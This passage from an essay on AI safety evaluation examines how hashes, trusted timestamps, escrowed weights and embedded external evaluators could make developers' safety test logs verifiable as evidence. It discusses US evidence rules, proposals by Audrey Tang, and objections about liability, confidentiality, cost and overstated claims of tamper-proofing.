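The United States has no equivalent presumption. Rule 902(14) of the Federal Rules of Evidence, in force since December 2017, is narrower. It lets a party use a written certificate from a qualified person, instead of a witness in court, to authenticate data copied from a device or file. Usually a technician hashes the original and the copy and certifies that the values match. The party must give the other side notice and a fair chance to challenge the certificate.

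This shows only that the copy matched the original on the day the technician made it. To rule out earlier changes, the developer would need a hash that an outside party received in March. The developer would then have to prove the date of receipt, possibly with a certificate from the timestamp authority under Rule 902(13), which covers records generated by an electronic process.

The EU presumption likewise doesn't cover changes made before the timestamp, and an authentic record may have been false from the start. In a US court, the rule against hearsay also restricts written statements offered as proof of what they describe. Companies often rely on the exception for business records, which someone must have made as a regular practice, at or near the time of the events recorded. The judge can still exclude these records if the circumstances suggest they are untrustworthy. A developer that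 hashes every test's files on the day of the test is therefore in a better position than one that hashes a few selected files after an incident.

None of this helps an opposing party who can't get the files. *Barriers to Evidence in AI-Related Cases and the Privatization of Proof* (Cen, Ismael and Zheng) describes a "Catch-22" in which a party can't show why it needs a file without first seeing it. A California court refused a defendant access to the source code of TrueAllele, a DNA-matching program, partly because published descriptions of the method seemed sufficient. A New Jersey court later granted access to the same program's code in a case where the defence could point to an audit of a similar program, which had found a design choice that the documentation didn't reveal. In a Canadian immigration case, officials had deleted the relevant spreadsheets daily.

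A published manifest would help in such disputes because the opponent could request a particular file by name and use the manifest to rebut any claim by the developer that the file had never existed. US courts can penalise a party that fails to preserve evidence, but the harshest penalties require proof that the party meant to deprive the other side of it.

### What developers and evaluators do now

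Hashes of open-weight models are easy to find. Hugging Face displays a SHA-256 hash for each large file it hosts, and NVIDIA signs the models in its catalogue. These hashes identify the downloaded files, but they don't show that the developer tested the same files unless its evaluation report lists the same hashes.

Tang (2026), in *Safety Cases We Can Check Together*, writes that frontier releases carry no build identity, such as a hash of the deployed version. There is no well-known exception among the leading closed models. There is also no well-known case of a developer or evaluator publishing timestamps from an outside party for its safety test logs. Some may obtain timestamps without publishing them, but readers can't use those.

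Developers have put more effort into giving outsiders access. In *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026), Apollo Research writes that outside testers often used to receive only the final version of a model, shortly before release. Apollo argues that such tests could not have caught the problem behind the Hugging Face incident, because the problem arose much earlier in development. It wants evaluators to work inside the companies with the same access as employees.

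On 16 November 2026, OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors for a first phase of such work. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, approves of the choice of assessors but argues that the arrangement falls short of Sam Altman's September pledge of employee-level access. An embedded evaluator would be well placed to hold anchors, because they could compute the root of each test log and keep it outside the company. They might also notice a test that nobody logged.

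### The case for adoption

The OpenAI and Anthropic incidents of summer 2026, and a similar one that Meta disclosed, are the best argument for better records. In *Who checks what AI can do?*, Holz credits the companies for reporting them but adds that outsiders had no way to discover, reproduce or verify what had happened. More access would help with some of this, but it is only a start, as the title of Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) implies. An evaluator who reads a log but can't later prove what was in it has little to show a regulator.

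Audrey Tang, who helped set up Taiwan's AI Evaluation Center in 2023, proposes three steps:

1. The developer adds a hash of each deployed version to the model's public identifier and makes its answers repeatable, so that others can replay them.
2. It runs the tests for its system card, the safety report published with a model, inside a TEE that attests to the complete transcripts and the hashes of the inputs.
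3. It puts an identical copy of the model in escrow and commits in advance to a schedule for revealing it, for example once public models are already stronger on every tracked risk.

A developer could publish the hash now, but making its model's answers repeatable would take longer. The second step is much harder for the largest models, and it would not reveal a test run outside the TEE. The third would preserve old weights, which the laws and the Code don't require anyone to keep. But an escrowed model could be stolen, and someone has to decide when the condition for revealing it has been met. A fixed date would be easier to enforce than Tang's example, but less safe.

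In *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises*, Dong makes a related case for cooperation between China, the United States and other countries. Dong argues that scientists should build technical checks while trust is scarce, so that governments can rely less on trust. Using foreign laboratories as witnesses for a developer's log would be one such check.

### Objections

Company lawyers may worry, with reason, that a timestamped record will be used against the company. If a test in March showed that a model could break into networks, and the company released it in April without safeguards, a signed and dated transcript would be excellent evidence for a plaintiff. Such records can also protect an honest company. The New York and Illinois laws forbid materially misleading statements about catastrophic risk but exempt those made reasonably and in good faith. A developer accused of hiding a danger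 could use a timestamped record to show that its tests had found nothing. But this protects only developers whose records help them, so a purely voluntary scheme is likely to miss the cases that matter most. A regulator or a large customer would have to require the records.

Developers also fear revealing their plans. Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025), in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation*, argue that outside testing has to protect both the developer's model and the evaluator's unpublished questions. Salted hashes and fixed publication times hide most of what a competitor would want from a test log, and a developer that doesn't want to publish the roots can give them to an evaluator under a confidentiality agreement. Tang's public model hashes, however, would reveal every time a company changed the model behind its service, and hiding those changes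 would defeat the purpose of the hashes. Companies may reasonably dislike this, but customers who build products on the model have a strong claim to know when it changes.

The basic measures cost little. Hashing one terabyte takes minutes, and at an assumed price of $20 per terabyte a month, storing a terabyte of weights for five years would cost $1,200 per copy. Staff time costs more, since someone has to write the manifest code, look after the keys and salts, and investigate each mismatch. Most of the expense in the double-blind pilot came from legal agreements and code review, which suggests that people are the main expense in advanced schemes too. According to MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance*, the pilot's technical report cited NVIDIA's measurements to put the computing overhead of its GPU-based TEE at under 5%. That figure is for a model that fitted on one GPU,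 so it is weak evidence about the largest models. A small university team could skip the TEE and still hash its folder and get a timestamp in an afternoon.

False confidence is a harder problem. A press release that calls a test "cryptographically verified" will impress readers who don't know that the proof covers only changes after a certain date. Zhao and colleagues advise auditors to treat "our logs are complete and tamper-proof" as at least two claims, one about changes and one about omissions, and to accept that no check can show that a log is tamper-proof. The auditor should write the published statement, because few marketing departments would choose wording as narrow as the evidence, such as: "These 1,024 transcripts have not changed since 17:05 on 1 March; nobody outside the company has checked whether there were other runs."
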